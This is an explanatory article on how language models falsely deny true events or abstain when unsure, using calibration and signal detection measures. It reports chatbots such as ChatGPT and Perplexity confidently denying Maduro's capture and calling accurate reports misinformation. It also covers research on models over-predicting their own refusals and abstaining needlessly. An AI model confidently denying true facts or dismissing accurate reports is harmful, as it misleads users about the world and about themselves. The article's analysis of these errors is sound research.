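# Confident False Denial and Abstention in Language Models' Self-Knowledge

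## Claims, denials and "I don't know"

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask chatbots about the world and about the chatbots themselves, such as whether they know a certain fact, whether they wrote a certain sentence, or how they would act in a certain situation. A confident false denial is a flat "no" when the correct answer is yes. An abstention, such as "I don't know", leaves the question open. A chatbot that wrongly says an event never happened is as mistaken as one that invents an event, although the denial can seem cautious because it adds nothing to what is supposedly known.

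### The Maduro test

On 3 January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the event. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), ChatGPT also said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela and that nobody had captured Maduro. Other reporting confirms the capture. *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela* (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026) covers the press conference at which President Trump announced it that day, and *Trump says U.S. used 'discombobulator' weapon in Maduro raid* (Sullivan, 2026) places Maduro in New York on 5 January, on the way to federal court.

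In a passage that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT also suggested that the user's confusion might come from "sensational headlines", misinformation on social media, or mistaking sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises real-time web search, similarly replied that no US invasion had led to Maduro's capture, that he remained president as of late 2025, and that reports to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Marcus reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

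*Wired* called the false answers expected behaviour, because a language model's training doesn't cover events after its data end, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR disagreed. Its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI could hardly have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blamed the software that decides when to search. A Perplexity spokesperson had similarly told *Wired* that the company's own system flagged the question as likely fraud, which can lead it to spend less computation on the answer. The retest is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the Tow Center may have been testing a repaired product. Marcus found ChatGPT already answering correctly a couple of hours after *Wired*'s query and suspected that OpenAI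 had patched the fault by hand.

These accounts all explain why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it answered "no" when it could truthfully have answered "I don't know".

The problem also affected news more than a few hours old. On 6 January the philosopher Brian Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize. Earp reports that ChatGPT stood by a demonstrably false statement about recent history.

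### Three answers set against the truth

From here on, a *claim* is an answer that commits to yes on whether something happened, whether the model knows it, or whether the model said or did it. A *denial* commits to no, and an *abstention* commits to neither. This use of "claim" is narrower than the ordinary one, which covers any assertion. The table shows the possible answers to whether US forces captured Maduro, both for the case where they did and for the case where they did not.

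| Answer | If they captured him | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Yes, they did" | Correct | ERROR: false claim |
| Denial: "That didn't happen" | ERROR: false denial | Correct |
| Abstention: "I don't know" | No error about the event. ERROR about the speaker if the model could have answered correctly (unneeded abstention) | No error about the event. ERROR about the speaker if the model could have answered correctly (unneeded abstention) |

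ChatGPT's reply was a false denial. A denial, like a claim, rules out one way the world could be and needs evidence. A lack of reports can be evidence that an event did not happen, if the event would surely have left traces in the training data. But training data that end in September 2024 would contain no reports of a raid in January 2026, whether or not the raid took place.

An answer's row depends on what it claims about the event, not on whether it begins with "yes" or "no". If *Wired* had asked whether Maduro was still free, a "yes" would have been the same false denial of his capture. Anyone counting these errors therefore has to decide which statement is being tested before reading the answers.

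Longer answers may need to be judged one claim at a time, as Perplexity's did. CJR calls that answer technically accurate because it gave late 2025 as the limit of its information. That seems too generous, because the date appears only in the sentence about who was president. The sentence before it has no date and flatly denies that any US invasion had resulted in Maduro's capture. The reply combined a true statement about 2025 with a false denial about January 2026, and a reader in a hurry would have come away believing the denial. CJR warns that confident wrong answers like this may persuade people that they have been manipulated when what they had read was correct.

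"I don't know", in the bottom row of the table, is compatible with Maduro being either captured or free. But it is also a claim about what the speaker knows, and that claim can be false. A witness who remembers that the car was red but answers "I don't know what colour it was" has misreported their own memory without saying anything false about the car. A model can do the same without intending to. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right answer for 61% of the facts it said it did not know, on multiple-choice questions where guessing would have scored about 27%.

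Whether an abstention is unneeded also depends on whether the speaker is taken to be the language model alone or the whole system, including its tools. The language model inside ChatGPT had no way of knowing about the raid on 3 January, so "I don't know" would have been true from the model alone. But news agencies had already published the story, so the same answer from ChatGPT with a working web search would have been an unneeded abstention.

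Whether a reply is an abstention or a denial also depends on how the question is worded. If someone asks "What was US inflation in June 2023?", the reply "I don't know" is an abstention. If someone asks "Do you know what US inflation was in June 2023?", the reply "No" is a denial, because the question is about the model's knowledge and "No" answers it. If the model can in fact produce the figure, both replies are errors, the first an unneeded abstention and the second a false denial.

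### Language models and their knowledge cutoffs

How a language model works determines what it means for the model to "know" something. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous collection of documents and gradually adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next in each document more probable. Further training on sample conversations and graded answers then makes the model respond to questions. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed.

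A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and "That didn't happen" may be a highly probable continuation of a question about an unfamiliar event. The model has no list of facts that it could check for a missing entry. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably gives the right answer when asked for it.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A chatbot can still discuss later events if the information is in the text it is working from, such as web search results or the "system prompt", the standing instructions that a company places at the start of a conversation.

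The published cutoff date only roughly marks where a model's knowledge ends. Developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), and it does not guarantee that the model has seen no later data. The model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the date, but it can also end well before it. The developer of Llama-3.3-70B gives December 2023 as the cutoff, but Qian and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on dated facts about the US economy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021. A model that claimed to know about every event before its official cutoff and none after it would therefore be wrong about some events in both periods.

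Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines the reliable cutoff as the date past which the model cannot answer questions reliably. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives this date as the end of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives it as the end of June for that later model, and also instructs the model to say it doesn't know, rather than guess, when it has no real basis for a name, a figure or another fact.

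The same company's instructions to another model distinguish denial from abstention almost explicitly. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the cutoff and tells the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without a search. The instructions also cover one later event, Anthropic's suspension of access to two of its own models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 could not have learned of this in training, so the instructions supply the facts and tell the model not to deny that the suspension happened. Anthropic would have little reason to include that last instruction if a false denial were not a real possibility. Only tests can show how far the model follows these instructions.

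### Calibration

Between a flat "no" and "I don't know" lie answers such as "probably not" and "almost certainly not". They lean towards a denial and state how strongly. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(the answer is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are right. Calibration applies to denials as well as claims. Suppose a chatbot answers "that didn't happen" to 100 questions about recent events, and 30 of the events did happen. Its denials were right 70% of the time, so a calibrated chatbot with the same information would have answered "probably not".

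One answer cannot show that a model is badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong about one time in a hundred when it is 99% confident, and the Maduro reply, though a false denial, could in principle have been one of those errors. To find out whether a chatbot's denials are too confident in general, a researcher needs many questions with known answers, some about events that happened and some about events that did not.

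A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If exactly half of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer yes, a model that gives yes a 50% chance on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help the user tell which answers are yes. Calibration does help a developer set a threshold for abstaining. If answers given with 60% confidence are right six times in ten, the developer can decide that this is too low for an unhedged answer and have the chatbot abstain below some higher figure.

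### What counts as self-knowledge

*Wired* asked about Venezuela, but a good answer depended on a fact about ChatGPT, which was whether it would have had the news if the raid had taken place. Saying "That didn't happen" makes sense only if the speaker would have heard about the event. This is one reason to treat false denials about the world together with false denials about the model.

Self-knowledge here means a model's answers about what it knows, what it said earlier, what state it is in and how it would behave. If a model says it doesn't know a figure, a researcher can check by asking for the figure in a separate conversation. If it says that it recommended a certain medicine earlier, or that it didn't write a paragraph someone now shows it, a researcher can check the transcript. Answers about its state are harder to check from outside, but an experimenter who has deliberately altered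 the model's internal activity can compare the model's answer with that change. If a model says it would never follow a certain kind of instruction, a researcher can give it the instruction and see whether it complies.

The answer in each case can be checked. Whether language models have feelings is outside the subject because there is no agreed way to check the answer. "No, I have no feelings" is a denial in form, but we can't tell which column of the table it belongs in without knowing whether it is true.

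Here, "denial" means saying no, and implies neither a motive nor a hidden awareness of the truth. In everyday speech it can suggest either, since a person "in denial" refuses to face something and a politician who "denies everything" may well be lying. ChatGPT's reply of 3 January looks more like what clinicians call confabulation, a false statement made without intent to deceive and typically with conviction, although confabulating patients tend to err towards yes. A false "no" may come from missing information, the wording of a question, habits acquired in training or something closer to concealment, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

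## When "no" is justified and when only "I don't know" is

People rarely have a memory of something *not* happening. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man if he and Richard Nixon had ever shaken hands. The man was sure they hadn't, and explained that it was "not something that one would forget". He reasoned that he would know if it were true, and since he didn't know it, it was false.

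Collins and three colleagues described this reasoning in 1975 as the *lack-of-knowledge inference*. Logic textbooks list a similar argument, the argument from ignorance, among the fallacies, because a statement can be true without anyone having evidence for it. Still, the inference can make its conclusion very probable if the speaker would have known had the statement been true. Most people would remember meeting Nixon but might well forget meeting a junior diplomat. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture doesn't meet this condition, because the capture could happen without ChatGPT knowing about it.

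### What people conclude from a blank memory

Gentner and Collins tested the inference on 14 undergraduates, who rated how likely a character was to have had some experience, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story the character had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated the chance that she had also seen a robin. In other versions she did not remember ever seeing a robin, and the students rated the chance that she had seen one and forgotten it.

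Across ten such stories, the missing memory lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. The drop was much larger for memorable things such as a robin (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for less memorable ones such as a wren (from 0.12 to −0.59). The rating averaged −1.46 when an expert on the subject had no memory of the thing, but −0.10, which is close to "I don't know", when a novice had none.

The students were judging other people's memories, and how people judge their own is less clear. Gentner and Collins suspected that people count how many similar things come to mind. Someone who can list many birds but not a robin would then be surer of never having seen one. Their second experiment found the opposite. The missing memory lowered ratings by 1.32 points when the character remembered two similar things, but by only 0.63 when she remembered five. They thought the longer list might have drawn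 attention away from what the character knew, so the experiment doesn't settle how people decide that they would have known. A chatbot asked about an unfamiliar event must also decide whether it would have known about it.

Strack and Bless (1994) later tested people's own memories in *Memory for Nonoccurrences*. When people could not recollect a memorable item, they confidently denied having seen it. With less memorable items, they were less confident and relied on other clues, including the wording of the question. Asking "Did you see the hammer?" rather than "a hammer" suggests that there was one.

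*Memory for nonoccurrences* (Ghetti, 2003) also varied how much people expected to remember. Participants were worse at rejecting unremarkable new items than striking ones. Those told that other participants had forgotten a great deal accepted even more of the unremarkable items, but their answers on striking ones did not change. *If It Happened, I Would Remember It* (Ghetti and Alexander, 2004) found that even five-year-olds rated striking events as more memorable. Younger children were still less likely than older children and adults to use this to reject events that had never happened, so knowing that an event would be memorable is apparently not enough to make someone apply that knowledge.

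Rotello's *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence* (1999) reports four experiments with no evidence for the effect. People's judgments of how striking a new item was did not predict whether they rejected it, and instructions meant to change their strategy made no difference. People may therefore use the inference less in routine memory tests than when someone asks them about Nixon. How often people use the inference does not determine whether it is sound.

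A blank memory can also lead to "I don't know". In *Decisions About Ignorance* (1981), the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey had people memorise statements about fictional characters, some of which said outright that a certain fact was unknown. Participants later answered "don't know" faster when they had learned nothing about a question than when they had learned that its answer was unknown. Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people first search their memory quickly for anything relevant and say "don't know" at once if they find nothing. In their account, "don't know" comes more slowly when people do find something, because they have to examine it before concluding that it doesn't answer the question. *Knowing That You Don't Know* (Klin, Guzmán and Levine, 1997) extended this work to stories in six experiments. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) treats quick quitting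 as a way to save time for easier questions.

The man who was asked about shaking Nixon's hand searched his memory and found nothing, as did the participants who quickly said "don't know." He expected to remember the handshake if it had happened, but the participants had no reason to expect a memory because nobody had told them anything about what they were asked.

### How much a missing trace shows

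Probability theory gives the strength of the inference. Let *p* be the chance that the event happened, as judged before the speaker searches for any trace of it. Let *r* be the chance that the event, if it happened, would have left a trace that the speaker can find. If things that did not happen never leave traces, then

P(happened | no trace) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

The numerator is the chance that the event happened and left no trace. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the event did not happen.

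If half of 200 possible events happened, *p* = 0.5. If *r* is 0.95, 95 of the 100 real events left a trace and 5 did not. The speaker draws a blank on those 5 and on the 100 that never happened, so 5 of the 105 blanks are for real events. The table gives this case and two others, with examples that only illustrate the values of *r*.

| Chance of a trace (*r*) | Example for a language model | P(happened \| no trace), for *p* = 0.5 |
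|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A president's capture, years before the cutoff | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | A village council's vote, years before the cutoff | 0.44 |
| 0 | Any event after the cutoff | 0.5 |

In the last row, the missing trace is not evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.5 and a flat "no" would be wrong half the time.

The starting chance matters too. If an event was 90% likely to begin with, a blank at *r* = 0.95 still leaves a 31% chance that it happened. If only one such event in a hundred happens, a "no" after the cutoff will be right 99 times in a hundred, but only because such events are rare. Armies seldom capture presidents, but that is a weak defence of ChatGPT, because users are much more likely to ask about a capture after reading that one has happened. The question should therefore raise *p*, though not to 1, because people also ask about rumours and hoaxes.

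For a language model, *r* depends on whether someone wrote about the event before the training data ended, whether training stored the fact in the model's parameters, and whether the question prompts the model to recall it. Any of these conditions can fail even for events before the published cutoff, so *r* can be close to zero for them, as it was for Llama-3.3-70B on later economic figures.

The same reasoning applies when a chatbot answers questions about itself. A user might ask whether it recommended a certain medicine earlier in a conversation. If the whole conversation is in the text the chatbot is working from, *r* is close to 1 and a "no" can be well founded. If the user means a different conversation, and the chatbot has no copy or summary of it, *r* is 0 and the chatbot can only say that it doesn't know.

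### Whether models keep the two answers apart

Someone can deny a statement *p* by saying "not *p*" or abstain by saying "I don't know whether *p*". Language models seem to distinguish these well when describing someone else. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models what a character called Robin would be likely to say in various situations. In one, a statement such as "The side gate is closed" was true, but Robin had no evidence about it and no view. Claude Haiku 5.5 divided its weight among four possible remarks, giving 84% to "I don't know whether *p*" and 6% to "not *p*". K2-Horizon-3.7B, a much smaller model, gave them 79% and 8%.

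Deciding what a missing entry in a record means is harder. Database researchers distinguish a *closed-world assumption*, under which anything missing from the record is false, from an *open-world assumption*, under which it is unknown. A complete railway timetable justifies the closed-world assumption, since a train it doesn't list doesn't run. If the record is a traveller's notes on the trains they happened to see, an unlisted train may still run, so only the open-world assumption is justified.

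*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models short sets of facts and rules, and stated which kinds of fact each set covered completely. In one example, software may go into use if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed its tests but shows no approval. The correct answer to "May it go into use?" is "false" if the record of approvals and permissions is complete, and "unknown" if it is incomplete.

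The hardest version declared some kinds of fact complete and left others open. Here DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 were always right when the answer was "unknown", but right only 62% and 57% of the time when it was "false". Their errors were mostly unneeded abstentions. Llama 4 Maverick answered nearly everything correctly, so unclear questions are unlikely to explain the other models' errors.

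Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, found mostly the opposite error. They built 2,500 pairs of examples that had the same question and listed facts and differed only in the list's coverage. For instance, a phrase might be missing from all the paper titles shown for a conference. Its absence justifies "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but not if the list contains only the top 20 search results, or covers only the main track when the question is about all tracks.

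| Model, without special instructions | Answered "no" when "unknown" was right | Answered "unknown" when "no" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% |

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether a list was complete. They treated most lists as complete, answering correctly for 86% to 100% of the complete lists but at most 25% of the partial ones.

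Min and colleagues conclude that different instructions mostly reduce one error while increasing the other. Qwen's results fit this conclusion. When they explained the rule to Qwen and also told it to prefer "unknown", its wrong "no" answers fell to 13%, from 27% with the explanation alone, but its wrong "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. The results for step-by-step reasoning fit less well, because it reduced both errors in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma.

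The two benchmarks may disagree because *ClosureBench* states which records are complete, while many of Min and colleagues' examples require the model to infer this. The benchmarks also tested different models, so this explanation is only a guess. *Not What You Meant* (2026) supports it a little, since three open-weight models showed no consistent default when its prompts didn't specify how to treat missing facts.

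All these experiments supply either the record or a description of what the speaker knows. None tests whether a model can tell how complete its *own* knowledge is, which it would need to do to answer a question like *Wired*'s.

### A rule for coding answers

A researcher who codes a model's answers should record what each answer claims about the event separately from whether the model had good grounds for the claim. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction about a model's internal knowledge. It counts a statement as false for a model only if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports its negation; a lack of support for the statement is not enough. If neither the statement nor its negation has enough support, the statement counts as neither true nor false.

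A denial is warranted if the speaker has direct evidence against the event, such as a reliable report that the supposed captive was at home that night. A missing trace can also justify a denial, provided the speaker's information covers the time and subject of the question and *r* is high enough for the confidence expressed. Suppose a researcher requires a flat "no" to be right at least 95% of the time. Then *r* must be at least about 0.95 when *p* = 0.5, and at least 0.994 when *p* = 0.9. The researcher can estimate *r* by asking the model open questions about events that did happen, from the same period and of similar prominence, and measuring the share it knows.

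Mixed answers then follow one rule: code the strongest commitment about the event, and treat everything else as the reason for it.

| Answer | Code | Warranted if |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no record of it, so it did not happen." | Denial | The event would almost certainly have left a record |
| "I have no record of it." | Abstention | The speaker really has no record and no other way to tell |
| "I have no record of it, and I would expect one." | Hedged denial | The event would probably have left a record |
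| "My data end before that date, so it did not happen." | Denial | Never, for the reason given |
| "I can't confirm it, but the reports are misinformation." | Denial | The speaker has evidence that the reports are false |
| "I don't think it happened." | Hedged denial | The evidence leans towards no |

In ordinary English, the last answer, "I don't think it did", usually means "I think it didn't". Read literally, it looks like an abstention, because a person with no opinion also doesn't think that the event happened. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the ordinary reading affected two of their models' judgements of a similar sentence. A coder who can follow up should ask whether the speaker means "no" or "I can't tell".

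A warranted denial can still be false. At *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.95, about one in 21 will be, and these errors don't mean that the rule for saying "no" is faulty. A model that answers "no" to every question about events after its cutoff will be right whenever the event didn't happen, but it has no grounds for that answer. When *r* is close to 1, answering "I don't know" is a mistake. The man would have abstained needlessly if he had said that he didn't know whether he had ever shaken Nixon's hand.

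## Measuring what is known separately from the tendency to say yes or no

A count of false denials doesn't show what caused them. A respondent may deny many true statements because they know little, or because they say "no" whenever they have a doubt. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a similar problem in radiology. In the 1940s, radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others before they reported a problem.

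*Signal detection theory* gives separate measures of how well a respondent tells true items from false ones and how readily the respondent says yes. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone, and later applied it to memory, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The researcher needs a set of true items and a set of false ones. In a test of whether a chatbot can recognise its own earlier statements, the true items would be sentences it wrote and the false items would be sentences it did not. Each yes-or-no answer then has one of four outcomes.

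| Answer | True item | False item |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (claim) | Hit | False alarm, or false claim |
| No (denial) | Miss, or false denial | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true items that get a "yes". The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false items that get a "yes". The shares of true and false items that get a "no" are 1 − *H* and 1 − *F*, so *H* and *F* together fully describe performance.

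The theory assumes that every item gives the respondent some amount of evidence on a single scale. For a person, the evidence might be how familiar a sentence feels. For a language model, it might be how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the next token. True items give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some false items give more evidence than some true ones. In the simplest version, the evidence from true items and the evidence from false items follow overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the standard deviation of each curve is the unit of evidence. The respondent says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a level called the *criterion*.

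Two formulas recover the distance between the curves and the position of the criterion from *H* and *F*:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. *Discrimination*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for a respondent who can't tell true items from false ones. c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means a response bias towards yes (*liberal*), and a positive c means a bias towards no (*conservative*). Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

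### Two respondents who know equally much

Suppose respondents A and B each answer questions about 100 true and 100 false items. A says "yes" to 90 of the true items and 50 of the false ones. B says "yes" to 50 of the true items and 10 of the false ones.

For A, d′ = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c = −½(1.28 + 0) = −0.64. For B, d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c = −½(0 − 1.28) = +0.64. A and B discriminate equally well, and each gives 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. But A makes 50 false claims and 10 false denials, while B makes 10 false claims and 50 false denials. Someone who counted only false claims would think B far more reliable.

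If the peak for false items is at 0 on the evidence scale, A's criterion is also at 0, and the peak for true items and B's criterion are both at 1.28. Because half of the items are true, an item exactly at A's criterion has a 31% chance of being true, and one exactly at B's has a 69% chance. A therefore says "yes" to some items that are probably false, and B says "no" to some that are probably true.

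People can shift their criterion while their discrimination stays almost the same. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) had 112 students study computer-generated figures that looked so alike that the students could hardly tell them from new ones afterwards (average d′ = 0.13). In one task, the students were told that 70% of the figures were old in some parts of the test and 30% in others. Without feedback on their answers, their average c was −0.34 when most figures were old and +0.27 when most were new, while d′ stayed below 0.2. The students still shifted their criterion too little, since with so little memory to go on, they could have been right about 70% of the time in the mostly old parts by always answering "old". Kantner and colleagues conclude that people are reluctant to ignore evidence even when it is plainly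 worthless.

A language model's criterion can depend on the prompt, so a bias measured under one prompt may not be the same under another. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether the word "the" was missing from a sentence. Some prompts warned that one answer carried a high risk. In every task, GPT-5's c was below −0.6 when the warning concerned one answer and above +0.6 when it concerned the other, a gap about as large as the one between A and B. The other two models mostly moved in the same direction. The warnings also changed GPT-5's d′ in a few comparisons, by as much as 41%.

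A strong bias can also cancel the benefit of good discrimination. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse certain requests, then made those requests in fresh conversations. Llama 3.1 405B discriminated better than GPT-5.2 (d′ of 3.29 against 2.40), but only 80% of its predictions were right, against 89% for GPT-5.2, because it predicted refusal far too readily (c = −0.86).

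### Adding "I don't know"

A respondent who may abstain needs two criteria. They claim above the upper one, deny below the lower one, and say "I don't know" in between. Suppose a respondent with the same d′ as A and B uses B's criterion for claims and A's for denials. The table compares this respondent's results with those of A, B and a respondent who never abstains and has a single criterion halfway between the peaks.

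| Criterion | Right | False claims | False denials | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (respondent A) | 140 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.28 (respondent B) | 140 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 148 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 0 for denials, 1.28 for claims | 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

A developer who wants fewer false claims from a model could raise its criterion from 0.64 to 1.28. False claims would fall from 26 to 10, but false denials would rise from 26 to 50. If the developer instead adds a region of abstention, both kinds of error fall to 10. The model then answers 120 of the 200 questions, but 83% of its answers are right, compared with 74% when it answers everything.

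If the respondent had answered the 80 questions it abstained on, using the single criterion at 0.64, it would have gotten 48 right and 32 wrong. Whether it is worth giving up 48 right answers to avoid 32 wrong ones depends on how bad a wrong answer is. It is also debatable how many of the 48 abstentions were unnecessary, because 60% accuracy on yes-or-no questions is only slightly better than guessing.

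Dropping abstentions can inflate d′. The respondent with two criteria would then seem to have *H* = 50/60 and *F* = 10/60, which gives d′ = 1.93 rather than the true 1.28. The researcher should instead keep all the items and calculate d′ twice, counting abstentions once as denials and once as claims. Both calculations give 1.28 here. This method assumes that "I don't know" indicates middling evidence. If a model abstains out of habit on a certain topic, the two results may disagree, and the researcher should ask the same questions again without the option to abstain.

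### Monitoring and control

The decision to abstain involves two abilities, which the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith call *monitoring* and *control*. In their account, a person first finds the best answer they can. They then judge how likely it is to be right (monitoring) and decide whether to give it by comparing that probability with a threshold that depends on what is at stake (control).

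In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) distinguish the quantity of a report from its accuracy. If a witness names three of the five people present and nobody else, the quantity is 60% and the accuracy is 100%. If the witness also names someone who was absent, the quantity stays at 60% but the accuracy falls to 75%.

In their first experiment, 71 students had to answer 60 general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again and could leave questions blank. Some students won one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while others lost ten for a wrong answer. When the students had to produce the answers themselves, 47% of their forced answers were right. When they could leave questions blank, accuracy rose to 76% under the mild penalty and 88% under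 the severe one. A simple threshold on the earlier confidence ratings correctly predicted 92% of all the students' decisions to answer or withhold. The average estimated threshold was 0.61 under the mild penalty and 0.84 under the severe one.

Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment shows what happens when monitoring fails. They mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people are sure is Sydney. The option to withhold answers raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on deceptive ones. On the deceptive questions, students still withheld the answers they were less sure of, but their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the deceptive questions were also harder, the researchers assembled a set of ordinary and very difficult questions on which students had got only 11% right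 when forced to answer. The option to withhold raised accuracy on that set to 63%. Students who knew equally little about two sets of questions could therefore give a fairly trustworthy report on one and a very poor one on the other.

Koriat and Goldsmith argue that d′ from an ordinary yes-or-no memory test can't separate how much a person remembers from how well they can judge what they remember. *No Special K!* (2007) later brought the decision to withhold an answer back into signal detection theory by treating the person's own right and wrong answers as the two kinds of item to tell apart. It used questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and varied the penalty for errors.

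This distinction separates two reasons a language model might abstain unnecessarily. The model may give its right answers no higher internal probability than its wrong ones. Lowering its threshold for answering would then produce more right answers but also many more wrong ones. Alternatively, its internal probabilities may help tell right answers from wrong ones, but its threshold may be too high, or it may not use those probabilities when deciding whether to answer. In that case, a developer could improve its answers without teaching it new facts.

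### Confidence at the wrong times

Researchers call judgements about the items *Type 1* and judgements about one's own answers *Type 2*. A respondent can be good at one and poor at the other. The *expected calibration error*, a common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, summarises calibration in a single number. To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

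A model with a worse calibration error can have more useful confidence scores. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is 0. The other is right 80% of the time and gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, but a user could avoid all its wrong answers by ignoring any with confidence below 95%.

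The *area under the Type 2 curve* measures this difference. For every confidence threshold, the researcher plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always gives 90% and 1 for the model that gives 95% or 60%. But the area is unaffected by calibration, so a researcher needs to measure that separately. In an example from Servajean and Servajean, a person who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one also scores 1.

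In Gondil's results, GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions about its own refusals. It gave that rating to 87% of all its predictions, so a high share among the wrong ones is expected. Accuracy is a better comparison. The predictions with the highest rating were right 89.8% of the time, against 88.9% for all predictions, so the ratings were of very little use for deciding which predictions to trust. Llama's ratings were misleading, because it was right 76% of the time when it gave the highest rating and about 94% of the time when it gave a lower one.

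A biased criterion can make confidence misleading. Suppose that B feels surer the further the evidence lies from B's criterion. B will then be least confident about items at 1.28, which have a 69% chance of being true. Items at 0.64 are as likely to be true as false, but B will deny them with more confidence because they lie further below the criterion. Researchers studying false denials should therefore calculate the Type 2 area for denials alone, as well as for all answers together.

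A model that knows less can be more accurate on the answers it is most confident in, if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli gave 5,000 trivia questions to several small open models and measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. Gemma-2 answered 62.7% correctly and Llama-3-Instruct 58.4%. Among the most confident half of each model's answers, however, Llama-3-Instruct was more accurate (82.8% against 80.1%). Its Type 2 area was also larger (0.83 against 0.76). Remaining errors in the automatic marking could explain part of the small lead in accuracy.

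The Type 2 area tends to rise with d′, so a model may seem to judge its answers better merely because the task is easier. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.9. *Meta-d′* corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal respondent would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and dividing it by the actual d′ shows how much of the available information the ratings used. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 across the three models and three tasks. It is suited to questions with two possible answers. Cacioli argues that, for open questions, the calculation derives both meta-d′ and d′ from the same table of right and wrong answers, which forces the ratio close to 1 however good the model's judgement is.

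### Four ways to misread the numbers

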